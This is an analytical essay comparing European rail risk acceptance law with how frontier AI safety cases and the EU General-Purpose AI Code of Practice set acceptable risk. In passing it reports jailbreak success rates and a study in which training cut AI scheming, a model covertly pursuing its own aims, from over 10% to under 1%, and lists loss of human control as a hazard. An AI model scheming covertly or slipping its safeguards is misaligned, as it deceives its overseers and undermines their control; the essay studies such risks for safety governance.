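# Setting acceptance thresholds for AI safety cases with rail risk acceptance principles

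## Safety cases and the question of how much risk is acceptable

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it for a regulator or reviewer, who decides whether the company may go ahead. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries followed, including aerospace, railways and healthcare. Since 2024 the idea has spread to frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a research programme on them.

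Engineers know fairly well how to set out such an argument, but the form of a safety case does not determine how much risk may remain. European railway law has rules for deciding this, and they might also work for catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI causes or enables very large loss of life or lasting loss of human control.

### A small example

Regulators used to rely mostly on prescriptive construction codes, and an operator who complied with them could claim to be safe. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) traces the move away from this approach to accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. The people responsible had safety standards but had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically. A safety case requires them to show this.

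Kelly divides a safety case into requirements, argument and evidence, and finds that authors tend to neglect the argument. They present hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine to cause a hazard) without explaining what they prove. Kelly remarks that a firm can have a document called the Safety Case that does not amount to a safety case.

Suppose a railway wants to install automatic barriers at a level crossing. A very small safety case might run like this:

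- Top claim: the crossing is acceptably safe to operate on this line, with about 100 trains a day.
  - Sub-claim 1: the engineers have found every credible hazard. Evidence: the hazard log and the minutes of the reviews behind it.
  - Sub-claim 2: the barriers fail to close for no more than one train in ten million. Evidence: a fault tree, bench tests and failure records for the same equipment elsewhere.
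  - Sub-claim 3: a driver already on the crossing when the barriers start to close has time to leave. Evidence: timings taken on site.

Engineers often draw such an argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Claims appear as "goals" and references to evidence as "solutions", while other symbols show the context, the assumptions and the reasoning connecting one level to the next. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group (2021) warns in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* that using the notation "does not establish the truth of that argument". The notation lets readers see what the author is claiming and where they could challenge it.

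Even if all three sub-claims are true, they do not establish the top claim. At 100 trains a day, one failure in ten million trains means one failure in about 274 years at a single crossing, which sounds very good. A national network with 5,000 such crossings would have about 18 failures a year, which sounds much worse, although the evidence is the same. To get from "one in ten million" to "acceptably safe", somebody has to add a premise about how many failures are too many, and no fault tree or bench test can supply it. Kelly explains "acceptably" by noting that nobody can achieve absolute safety, so a safety case has to measure the system against some idea of which risks are tolerable.

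Whether a system is acceptably safe also depends on its setting. In *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, the British Ministry of Defence advises against claiming only that a system is acceptably safe, and says the claim should name the operating concept. But a claim can name the setting and still leave "acceptably" undefined. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) includes an argument pattern for systems containing AI that has a place beside the top claim to define "sufficiently safe", and a separate argument that this definition is acceptable.

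Without an agreed definition, each organisation supplies its own. In *Is it safe enough?*, the rail consultant Jan van Veen (2014) describes the risk matrix, a grid of severity against probability. Red squares mark unacceptable risk, and yellow squares mark risk that the company should consider reducing. Each company chooses its own values for the axes, so the same risk can be red at one company and yellow at another.

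### Hazard, risk, principle and criterion

The definitions in Article 3 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, the law on assessing significant changes to European railways, are precise enough to use for AI as well.

A hazard is "a condition that could lead to an accident". At the crossing, an open barrier with a train approaching is a hazard, and the collision is the accident. Risk combines how often accidents and incidents cause harm with how severe that harm is.

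A risk acceptance principle is a rule for deciding whether the risk from a hazard is acceptable. The Regulation's three principles are to follow a code of practice, to compare the new system with a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use, and to estimate the risk explicitly. A risk acceptance criterion, which is easily confused with a principle, is the standard, numerical or not, against which an estimated risk is judged. An engineer who concludes that the risk from level crossing barriers is acceptable because they follow a recognised code has applied a principle without estimating anything. An engineer who calculates a failure rate of one in ten million also needs a criterion, such as a limit of one in five million, to judge whether that rate is acceptable.

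Under the definition, a risk that meets a criterion is low enough that nobody has to take "any immediate action to reduce it further". The risk can still be well above zero, and meeting the criterion does not rule out later action. The Regulation also defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", so nobody can call a railway safe without first deciding which risks are unacceptable.

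The Regulation defines risk using the *frequency* of harm, whereas Feakins and colleagues, who follow a general international safety guide, use its *probability*. The difference hardly matters for barriers that close millions of times a year, but it will cause difficulty for AI, because an event that has never happened and could happen only once has a probability but no observable frequency.

### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

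Rail law defines a catastrophic accident as one "typically affecting a large number of people and resulting in multiple fatalities", such as a derailment that kills ten passengers. A 2015 amendment introduced this wording, along with the "critical accident", which affects very few people and kills at least one. The predecessor of the present law, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 352/2009* (2009), had a single broader category that covered deaths, multiple severe injuries and major environmental damage.

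Harm from rail accidents also tends to stay near the track. *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (2017) rejects the term "societal risk" for railways on the grounds that a train accident, unlike a nuclear one, should not injure large numbers of people in the surrounding area. Trains carrying dangerous goods are an exception, and van Veen mentions that the Dutch authorities assess routes for these trains under a separate criterion for group risk.

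Writers on AI use "catastrophic" for much larger harms than rail law does. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) give as examples tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. Clymer and colleagues, in an earlier 2024 framework, set the minimum at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. The category has no upper limit, and the scenarios include human extinction. Even thousands of deaths would exceed the toll of almost any train accident, so a failure rate that rail law tolerates for "catastrophic" accidents cannot simply be applied to "catastrophic" AI risk.

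### Top claims in AI safety cases

Buhl and colleagues sketched what a safety case for a frontier AI model might contain, using an imaginary model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use. The top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk in that deployment. The sketch defines risk as unacceptable if the model has a probability of 10<sup>-7</sup> (one in ten million) or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It supports the top claim with an "inability" argument, that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This argument sets red lines for dangerous capabilities and uses evaluations to show that the model has not crossed them.

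They meant the sketch only as an illustration and did not claim that such a case would be sound. The evidence consists of test reports, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), expert consultation on where the red lines should go, and a forecast of how far later enhancements could raise the model's capabilities. None of this provides an estimate of yearly probability, so a reviewer could accept every item and still be unable to tell whether the risk was one in ten million or one in ten thousand. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to avoid this problem by using qualitative objectives or indirect ones such as capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer commits to add safeguards or stop. They thought that direct measures of risk should come later.

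Direct measures have been slow to arrive. In 2025, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute still listed the choice of top claim as an open problem. A cyber risk template from late 2024 by Goemans and colleagues includes the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", which is very hard to support because it is absolute. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues published an example with the top claim "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact". They define its terms but give neither a probability nor a number of deaths. Of all these claims, only the one in the 2024 illustration has a figure that a model could pass or fail.

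Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that acceptance criteria for frontier AI are mostly capability thresholds, whereas older safety-critical industries use the severity and likelihood of harm. They list how to tie the criteria to harm as an unsolved problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose critical threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. This is closer to harm than a test score, but it doesn't involve probability either. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) sorts developers' published safety claims into types, such as claims that a model stays below a threshold, that its safeguards are adequate, or that the remaining risk is tolerable. Each of these needs an external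 standard, as the level crossing did.

McDermid and colleagues contrast traditional targets for unsafe failures, which are around one in a million operations or hours, or lower, with tests of AI models in which jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) succeeded tens of percent of the time. They rightly add that the comparison depends on the context of use. Most successful jailbreaks harm nobody, so the relevant figure is how often one leads to a disaster.

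### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins et al., at the University of York, reviewed the AI safety case literature and concluded that it departs from established practice in ways that undermine its own rationale. Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. both recommend safety cases partly because safety-critical industries have long used them, which is a good reason only if AI safety cases also use those industries' methods.

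Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment, whereas in established practice a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service. An AI safety case argues, in effect, that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and a birdstrike test is one step among many. For an AI model, such decisions would include removing material on weapons from the training data, or asking before training whether a new architecture would make the model's reasoning harder to read. The objection applies more to Clymer and colleagues, who confine themselves to a "deployment window", than to Buhl and colleagues, who describe the safety case as a living document that the developer starts early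 and keeps updating. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that description but find it brief.

They also ask what counts as a hazard and who decides. Goal misspecification, in which training gives a model a different goal from the one its developers intended, is a well-known hazard, and they ask whether it belongs in the safety case only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. A safety engineer would identify the hazards first and then sort them by severity. An analysis that begins with a definition of catastrophe may leave out the smaller failures that lead up to one.

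Some of the other objections are weaker. Feakins and colleagues fault the cyber template for resting a claim directly on evidence, but the template uses a different notation from GSN, the one they use, and GSN itself allows this. They also object to "risk cases", in which a second team argues that the system is dangerous, because the British defence ministry considered and rejected that method. Safety engineers evidently have not settled this question, since Habli, one of the three, had written with McDermid and Jia a year earlier that setting a risk case against a safety case "might have considerable merit" for advanced AI.

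The critique gives less guidance than one might hope on how much risk to accept. Feakins and colleagues hold that regulators, users and developers must decide together how much residual risk, the risk left after all safeguards, they will tolerate. In one of their examples, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer may accept the remainder as residual risk, but the size of the reduction does not show whether the remaining rate is acceptable.

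They also see a difficulty in that even a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe makes the severity seem infinite. They propose the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which lets a company stop once the cost of further measures is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This seems unlikely to help, because if the harm is infinite, any measure that lowers its probability has infinite benefit. No finite cost would then be disproportionate, and the developer could never stop. ALARP needs either a finite figure for the harm or a limit from another source.

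### Why the railways are a useful comparison

Frontier AI developers each write their own acceptance rules for models that people use in many countries, and Europe's railways once had a similar problem with national rules. Britain applied ALARP. France used GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), which requires a new system to be, taken as a whole, at least as safe as the existing one. Germany used minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), which derives a risk limit from the lowest natural death rate of any age group. An argument that satisfies one of these rules may not satisfy another. In the 2009 regulation, the European Commission said that member states carried out their own assessments of systems that other states had already developed and proved safe, and that the lack of a common approach held back the opening of the rail market. The Commission responded with the Common Safety Method,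 a shared risk assessment procedure built around the three risk acceptance principles. Britain's regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, explains in its *Common safety method guidance* that a common process makes it easier for one state to accept another's assessment. The older rules can also be combined. The Swiss railways take upper limits for individual risk from MEM and then use ALARP to decide on further measures, according to an article in Global Railway Review.

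## How European rail law decides whether a change is safe enough

The Common Safety Method applies only when a railway makes a change. The change can be technical, such as new signalling, or operational, such as a new rule for dispatching trains. It can also be a company reorganisation, if that could affect operations or maintenance. The company that wants to make the change is called the proposer and is responsible for the whole procedure. It is usually a train operator or the company that manages the track.

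The proposer first decides whether the change is significant. If it is, the proposer defines the system, identifies the hazards and uses the three risk acceptance principles to find measures that make the risk from each hazard acceptable. These measures become safety requirements, and the proposer must show that the system meets them before accepting the change.

### The significance test

A change that has no effect on safety drops out at once. For any other change, the proposer decides by expert judgement, using six criteria that the European Commission set out in Article 4 of the Regulation:

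- **Failure consequence:** the credible worst case if the system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it.
- **Novelty:** how new the change is to the railway sector, and to the company making it.
- **Complexity** of the change.
- **Monitoring:** whether the company would be unable to watch the change throughout its life and step in when necessary.
- **Reversibility:** whether the company would be unable to go back to the earlier system.
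- **Additionality:** what the change amounts to when added to recent safety-related changes that the company judged not significant.

Article 4 gives no weights, order or thresholds for the criteria. The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) gives one way to combine them. The proposer considers additionality first, because it determines what has to be assessed. A company that proposes change A soon after B and C may have to assess whether all three together are significant. This also stops companies from splitting a large change into small ones. The proposer then uses novelty and complexity to judge how uncertain the outcome is, and considers that uncertainty alongside the worst consequence. The change is significant if both are high and not significant if both are low. The proposer uses monitoring and reversibility to decide the cases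 in between.

The regulator also suggests a simpler approach. A proposer can reasonably call a change not significant if it is confident that it has found every hazard with more than a negligible risk and knows, or will easily find out, how to control them. So a change that nobody fully understands might be significant even when a larger but familiar one is not.

For a change that is not significant, the Regulation itself requires only documents that justify the decision. According to SaRS's *10 years of experience from using the CSMRA* (2021), which answers questions from webinars on the method, the company must still identify and control the risks systematically, and the only thing it can do without is an independent assessment body. In Britain, general health and safety law requires a risk assessment in any case.

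### Defining the system and finding its hazards

A system definition covers the system's purpose, functions and elements (including people), boundary, interfaces, environment, existing safety measures and the assumptions that limit the assessment. It has to cover emergencies and partial breakdowns as well as normal running. The Office of Rail and Road suggests testing whether the definition is complete by checking that the proposer can describe the system's elements, boundaries and interfaces as well as what it does.

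If the proposer does not yet know where the system will operate, it may assume the intended or most likely conditions, provided it records them. Whoever later puts the system into use reviews these assumptions against the real conditions.

The proposer must then use a competent team with wide expertise to identify "all reasonably foreseeable hazards" and enter them in a hazard record. For each hazard, the record lists the safety measures and the organisation responsible for them. The team needs to identify hazards only in enough detail to see where safety measures could control the risk.

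Some hazards need no further analysis because their risk is "broadly acceptable", meaning so small that adding any safety measure would be unreasonable. The Office of Rail and Road gives two examples: a meteorite impact, which is extremely severe but extremely rare, and a paper cut, which is common but trivial. It expects proposers to screen out few hazards this way. Proposers must still record these hazards and justify classifying them as broadly acceptable.

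The European Commission also requires that these risks together not exceed "a defined proportion of the overall risk", though the Regulation does not fix the proportion. If a company chose 5%, it could set aside 20 hazards that each contribute 0.1% of the overall risk, since they add up to 2%, but not 100 of them, which add up to 10%. Without this limit, a company could set aside a large risk by dividing it into enough small hazards.

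### Choosing a principle for each hazard

The proposer decides whether the risk from each hazard is acceptable, and may use a different principle for each hazard or combine several for one hazard. If a suitable code of practice or reference system covers a hazard, the Regulation treats the associated risk as acceptable and requires no further analysis. The Regulation ranks neither above the other, and the assessment body may not impose a choice. If neither covers a hazard, the proposer must estimate the risk explicitly, in numbers, in words or both.

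An example in *Managing Change* (Dacre and Lane, 2014) considers one hazard under all three risk acceptance principles. Dacre and Lane worked at RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, and based their examples on real decisions that they combined and simplified. In this one, a track company is building a station footbridge, and a derailed train could hit the supports. The European structural code specifies the forces that supports close to the track should withstand, but the company doubts that compliance is worth the expense at this station. It has built cheaper bridges elsewhere, but it cannot use them as reference systems because the speed of the trains and the curve of the track may make the risk greater here.

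That leaves explicit estimation. The company calculates that somewhat stronger supports would bring safety benefits worth half their cost. A wall that meets the code would bring further benefits worth a tenth of the extra cost. Because the estimates are uncertain, the company decides that ALARP requires the stronger supports, even though they cost more than their estimated benefits, but not the wall.

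Less risk would have remained if the company had followed the code. Both designs count as acceptable, so the level of risk allowed under the Common Safety Method can depend on which principle the proposer uses. A proposer can also finish the procedure without calculating the total risk, because hazards covered by codes or reference systems need no estimate. The cap on broadly acceptable risks refers to the overall risk, but expert judgement is enough to show that the cap is met.

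### Driver-only trains, from proposal to operation

In another example, Dacre and Lane follow a change from the significance test to operation. A train operator wants to remove the guards from its trains to save money. Other operators already run trains without guards, but the change is new to this company, and mistakes when a train leaves a platform can kill people. The company therefore judges the change significant and appoints an assessment body.

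The company defines the system by visiting sites and reviewing existing documents, incident reports and safety data. This work also produces a first list of hazards, which the company reviews in a series of workshops. Trade union safety representatives sit on the steering group from the beginning. Another operator with three years' experience of driver-only trains on comparable lines joins the workshops, and the company can close many hazards by using that operation as a reference system.

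Local differences still need attention. Drivers will look back along the train at some platforms and use mirrors or camera monitors at others. Some platforms need more lighting, and stations near sports grounds and concert venues need extra staff when crowds are likely. The company runs test trains for six months, with a project manager and a union representative on board, to show that these measures are in place and work. The project team and the union sign off each platform separately.

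If a measure had proved inadequate or the trials had revealed a new hazard, the company would have had to reassess the risk. Once the assessment body has reported, the proposer declares in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards and their risks to an acceptable level, so the declaration does not cover hazards that nobody found.

In this example, the company discovers only after the service begins that drivers have trouble seeing the monitors in some sunlight, so it fits colour screens and hoods. Incident reports then fall by 80% between the six-month and twelve-month reviews. This suggests that the fixes worked, but both reviews take place after the guards have gone, so the figure cannot show whether the new service is as safe as the old one.

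### The law in 2026 and how companies use it

The Regulation, as amended in 2015, remains the basis of the method in the EU. On 24 June 2026, however, the member states' rail committee backed by consensus a mandate for the EU Agency for Railways to review the common safety methods, according to the Swedish transport agency's account of the meeting (Transportstyrelsen, *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet*, 2026). One aim is to define more clearly which changes are significant. The steps of the method will probably stay the same, because *CSM Review vision document* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025), a preparatory document for the mandate, proposed no change to the risk assessment process.

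Britain kept a corrected version of the Regulation when it left the EU. The Office of Rail and Road's December 2024 guidance describes the same steps, but the EU no longer accepts reports from British assessment bodies.

The EU agency has found that companies seldom apply the full method. In *Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)*, Jovicic (2018) reported that proposers consider only 2 to 5% of changes significant. He concluded that companies were misusing the significance test to avoid the formal process and the cost of an assessment body, and that some feared exposing internal problems. Their justifications were usually poor or missing, and different people in the same company could decide differently about the same change.

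The evidence is limited because only 38 of the 115 bodies the agency consulted replied, and 21 of these were assessment bodies, which get more work when companies declare more changes significant. The low share of changes declared significant may also be partly right, because many changes to a railway are small. Still, the national safety authorities recognised the pattern when the agency presented it to them, and seven years later Michiels and Spanhoff considered the conclusions mostly valid. They point out that a company hoping to avoid a risk assessment still has to assess the risks to show properly that a change is not significant. They suggest clearer criteria but advise against numerical thresholds, which companies might misinterpret or misapply.

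When companies do apply the method, they prefer codes of practice and, to some extent, reference systems. Jovicic found that they often forgot to check whether the code was relevant to the hazard. They rarely used explicit estimation, which most thought needed the most expertise and cost the most, though they still preferred it for signalling and innovative technology. Even when they used it, they seldom calculated a frequency. The two respondents who gave a figure said that 90% of these assessments were qualitative, and expert judgement seemed to be the usual method elsewhere too.

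### A new frontier model under the significance test

Rail law does not apply to AI models, but we can treat the developer of a frontier model as the proposer and the model's release as the change. Suppose the model is like the hypothetical one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, and anyone with a free account can use it.

The credible worst case includes thousands of deaths, unless the developer can show that the model lacks the necessary abilities or that outside barriers, such as DNA suppliers screening their orders, would prevent the harm. Novelty and complexity are high because developers learn much of what a new model can do only by testing it after training. Under the British method, an uncertain outcome and a severe consequence are enough to make the release significant.

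Monitoring and reversibility matter more for smaller releases, and both depend largely on how the developer distributes the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch how people use it and can withdraw it, although withdrawing it does not remove dangerous instructions that somebody has already copied. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy and run it unobserved. The Office of Rail and Road advises that a change is probably significant if the company cannot monitor it adequately or reverse its effects. By that standard, even a fairly modest release of weights would probably be significant.

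Additionality may be the most useful of the six criteria for AI. A developer might give a model a longer memory, then access to a web browser, then permission to act without asking the user each time. The developer could fairly call each step minor, but under the rail rule it would have to consider together all the steps since its last full assessment.

A developer could therefore apply the significance test today, without estimating any probabilities. The difficulty is that the proposer decides whether its own change is significant. In Britain the assessment body may not question that decision, and railway companies have evidently used this freedom. A developer racing a competitor to release a model would have at least as strong a motive to call the release routine.

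### Why general-purpose use defeats the system definition

Some parts of a system definition are easy to write for a frontier model. The developer can list the existing safety measures and the system's elements, such as the model, its input and output filters, and the software that monitors accounts.

The purpose is harder to state, because "to help users with whatever they ask" rules almost nothing out. The developer cannot list the functions either, since users keep finding new ones. Users also connect the model to their own software, to other models and perhaps to laboratory equipment, so the boundary and the interfaces differ from one user to the next. The environment is anywhere with an internet connection. The developer can describe what it built but not what the system does in use, so its definition is incomplete by the British test.

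Rail companies deal with unknown conditions by recording their assumptions for the next company to check. A manufacturer can therefore put a product on the market, and the train operator that installs it becomes the proposer of a new change, with its own route to assess. This could work for a hospital or a bank that builds a service on a frontier model, because it knows its own purpose, users and surroundings. The method fails when someone wants help with a weapon, because that person will not check the developer's assumptions. The developer cannot assume that such people will stay away, because misuse is one of the hazards it has to assess.

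An assessment of catastrophic risk may not need to describe every use of a model. The European Commission asks for hazards only in enough detail to show where safety measures would control them. A developer could start from a few catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, and work out what the model would have to do to cause one, which would leave most everyday uses out of the analysis. This is probably the most practical approach, but the developer would lose an important check. Railway engineers can go through a system's functions and interfaces one at a time and ask what happens if each fails, whereas a developer that starts from a list of catastrophes has no comparable way to find the ones missing from it.

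A developer could meet the legal duty, as worded, to identify all *reasonably foreseeable* hazards. It could assemble experts, study past incidents, have people attack the model and keep a hazard record. But the train operator in the example could draw on three years of another company's experience and still missed the sunlight on the monitors. The developer of a model with new abilities has much less experience to draw on. It could truthfully declare that it had controlled every identified hazard while a much worse one remained unidentified.

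A developer that also wanted to treat loss of human control like the meteorite, as too improbable to analyse, would have to explain why it was unreasonable to restrict access, add safeguards or postpone the release. A railway has no such options against meteorites. The developer would also need a rough estimate of the overall risk to apply the cap on broadly acceptable risks. Without one, it could not tell whether the hazards it had set aside were a small part of the total or nearly all of it, because a rare event can dominate the total. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, ten times as many as a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 deaths.

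The later steps are easier to apply to AI for hazards the developer has found. The developer might use a security standard to control the risk of weight theft, but would need to estimate the risk explicitly for a hazard with no suitable code of practice or reference system. Requirements for particular safeguards, such as a filter that must block certain requests, can also be tested.

A narrower release would let the developer supply much of the missing definition. If only vetted researchers can use the model, for a stated purpose and with a fixed set of tools, the developer can describe the boundary, the interfaces and the intended use. Giving more people access or connecting the model to more tools would then be a new change, which the developer would have to put through the significance test again.

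## Acceptance by following a code of practice

Railway companies prefer codes of practice to the other two risk acceptance principles, largely because a code spares them most of the analysis. The European Commission defines a code of practice as written rules that keep particular hazards under control if a company applies them correctly. If a frontier AI developer had such a code for a hazard such as model theft, it could treat that risk as acceptable without estimating probabilities.

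### The conditions in rail law

Points 2.3.1 to 2.3.8 of Annex I to the Regulation contain the rules. The proposer first works out whether codes cover one, several or all of the hazards. Each code must then meet three conditions:

- **Recognition:** the railway sector widely recognises the code. If it does not, the proposer has to justify using it and the assessment body has to agree.
- **Relevance:** the code is relevant to controlling this hazard in this system. It is enough that companies have already used it successfully in similar cases.
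- **Availability:** assessment bodies can see the code on request.

Some legal texts can also serve as codes, including the EU's technical specifications for interoperability (common technical rules for trains and track) and national rules that a member state has formally notified.

If a code meets the conditions and controls the hazard, the risk counts as acceptable. The proposer enters the code in the hazard record as a safety requirement, so the proposer must later show that it complied with the code. If the code cannot make the risk acceptable, the proposer has to find further measures using one of the other two principles.

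A proposer that departs from the code must show that its alternative is at least as safe. The company building the station footbridge in Dacre and Lane's example avoided this test by estimating the risk explicitly instead of relying on the structural code.

Codes also shorten the search for hazards. A proposer that relies on a code may limit its search to checking that the code is relevant and finding where its design deviates from it. If codes cover every hazard, only this limited search, the paperwork and the independent assessment remain. This saves considerable work, but the proposer might never look for a hazard that the code omits.

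### Fire in a passenger coach

Suppose a train operator is fitting new seats in old coaches, and one hazard is that a burning seat could fill the coach with smoke. The European standard for fire protection on trains, EN 45545, covers this hazard. A laboratory burns samples of the seat materials and measures how much heat and smoke they give off and how toxic the smoke is.

The limits depend on how hard it would be to escape. An ordinary coach that does not run through tunnels belongs to the lowest of three hazard levels. A sleeping car on the same line belongs to the middle level, because passengers need time to wake up. A sleeping car that runs through long tunnels belongs to the highest. The limits generally become stricter as the hazard level rises.

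The operator can easily show that the sector recognises the standard, since the EU's technical specification for passenger trains refers to it. The standard is relevant because it deals with seats in coaches of this kind, and the assessment body can obtain a copy. Once the operator has picked the right hazard level, bought seats that pass the tests and filed the certificates, the risk from burning seats is acceptable.

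The committee that wrote the standard has already decided how much fire risk may remain and expressed its decision as limits on heat and smoke. A safety case can therefore cite the standard where it would otherwise need a risk acceptance criterion, even though nobody has calculated how many passengers a year will die in seat fires.

If the operator preferred a traditional fabric that gives off too much smoke, it could propose adding a water mist system. It would then have to show, perhaps with full-scale fire tests, that passengers would be at least as safe as with compliant seats.

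### Why codes work and how they fail

Codes of practice incorporate lessons from past accidents. In 1978 a fire in a sleeping car at Taunton, England, killed 12 people after staff had stacked bags of linen against an electric heater. British Rail's next sleeping cars had smoke detectors and materials that burned less easily. An engineer who follows a modern fire standard applies the lessons of many such accidents without having to know about them.

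The same fire shows that a practice with a good record can become unsafe when the setting changes. Staff had stored linen in that place without trouble when the coaches had steam heating, but the type of heater had since changed.

New technology causes a similar problem. If passengers start to bring electric scooters on board, and the batteries burn hotter than anything the committee considered, a seat can pass every test and still catch fire too easily. The operator would have complied fully with a code that no longer controls the hazard.

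Companies can also comply without thinking. Jovicic found that they often skipped the relevance check, which suggests that this happens. Rail law requires an independent assessment, which gives some protection if the assessor checks relevance as well as certificates.

Codes also improve only if failures are frequent enough to learn from. Small fires on trains are common enough that a smoke limit that is too lax should eventually show up in accident records, but there are no such records to correct a code against an event that has never happened.

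### Testing the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", but gives little detail on how. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the expert groups that worked on its safety and security chapter. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, that chapter is meant for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, it sent developers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

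The EU Code meets the rail condition of availability, since anyone can download it. Recognition is less clear. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta said it would not sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. This is still wide support for a voluntary document, but companies signed it when it was new, whereas the railway sector recognises a fire standard after years of use.

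The EU Code also has a weaker legal effect than a rail code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* reserves the "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities would have to prove a breach, for harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission has requested, reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal. This contradicts CSET, which wrote in July 2025 that the Code's signatories would enjoy the presumption. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but the Code's text warns that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory had followed every measure and still broken the law.

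The relevance condition is the hardest to meet, because a rail code has to control a specific hazard. Most of the safety chapter instead describes a process for managing risk and leaves the developer to decide how to control each hazard.

### Who sets the acceptance criteria

Under Measure 3.4, the developer estimates the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The estimate may be numerical, but a score such as "moderate" or a matrix entry that combines an unlikely event with a high impact is enough.

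Under Measure 4.1, the developer writes its own acceptance criteria. It defines tiers for each risk by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer has to use tiers for the four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, it may choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It may include probabilities in the tiers but does not have to. The developer therefore has to consider the estimate from Measure 3.4 in its decision, but nobody has to compare that estimate with a limit.

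The developer also adds a safety margin because the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and users may get around the safeguards. Suppose a developer regards a score of 50% on a test of laboratory skills as dangerous. If it expects better software tools to add 15 points later, it might act when the model scores 35%. The EU Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. In their review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often include no margin.

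Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

Two developers can follow all of this and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. Suppose each has a model that could help a biology graduate produce a known pathogen. The first developer has set its limit at that ability, so it holds the model back until it has better safeguards. The second has set its limit at help with designing a new pathogen, which its model cannot provide, so it goes ahead. Both have measurable tiers, a margin and a written justification. The AI Office can question the second developer's reasoning and request changes, but the EU Code contains no limit on biological risk that the Office could cite.

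The EU Code also requires the *overall* systemic risk to be acceptable but does not specify how to add up the individual risks. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' frameworks mostly do not specify this either, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model.

Following the EU Code therefore does not make a hazard's risk acceptable in the rail sense. The Code is more like the Common Safety Method as a whole, which also prescribes steps for the company to carry out. But a railway proposer that estimates a risk explicitly must take its acceptance criteria from EU law or notified national rules, or base them on these, whereas an AI developer may write its own.

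CSET sees some protection in making developers define their criteria in advance, because this prevents them from relaxing their standards when a release is due. This is an advantage over deciding case by case, but a developer may still update its framework if it records what it changed and why and sends the AI Office the new version within five business days. It could therefore relax a limit before its next model reached it, though the regulator would see the change.

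Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that developers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing without being required to disclose these as decisions. This is a little too strong for signatories, who must give the AI Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and describe how they decided to proceed. The public sees much less, since developers have to publish summaries only under limited conditions, according to CSET.

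### Security measures that resemble a rail code

Appendix 4, on the security of the model and its weights, is far more specific and pairs each objective with a measure. The developer maintains a register of all devices and locations that store the weights, to keep track of every copy. It encrypts stored weights with at least 256-bit security and keeps the keys in a dedicated chip, to prevent access to them. It authorises only the people and software that need access, and reviews these permissions at least every six months. It checks the background of staff who could access the weights.

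An outside assessor can verify most of these measures, much as a rail assessor can read a fire test certificate. The rules for departing from the listed measures are also similar. A developer that does not use one of them must adopt another that achieves the same objective and explain how in its report to the AI Office. Rail law is probably stricter, because it requires the alternative to achieve at least the same level of safety, and two measures can achieve the same objective to different degrees.

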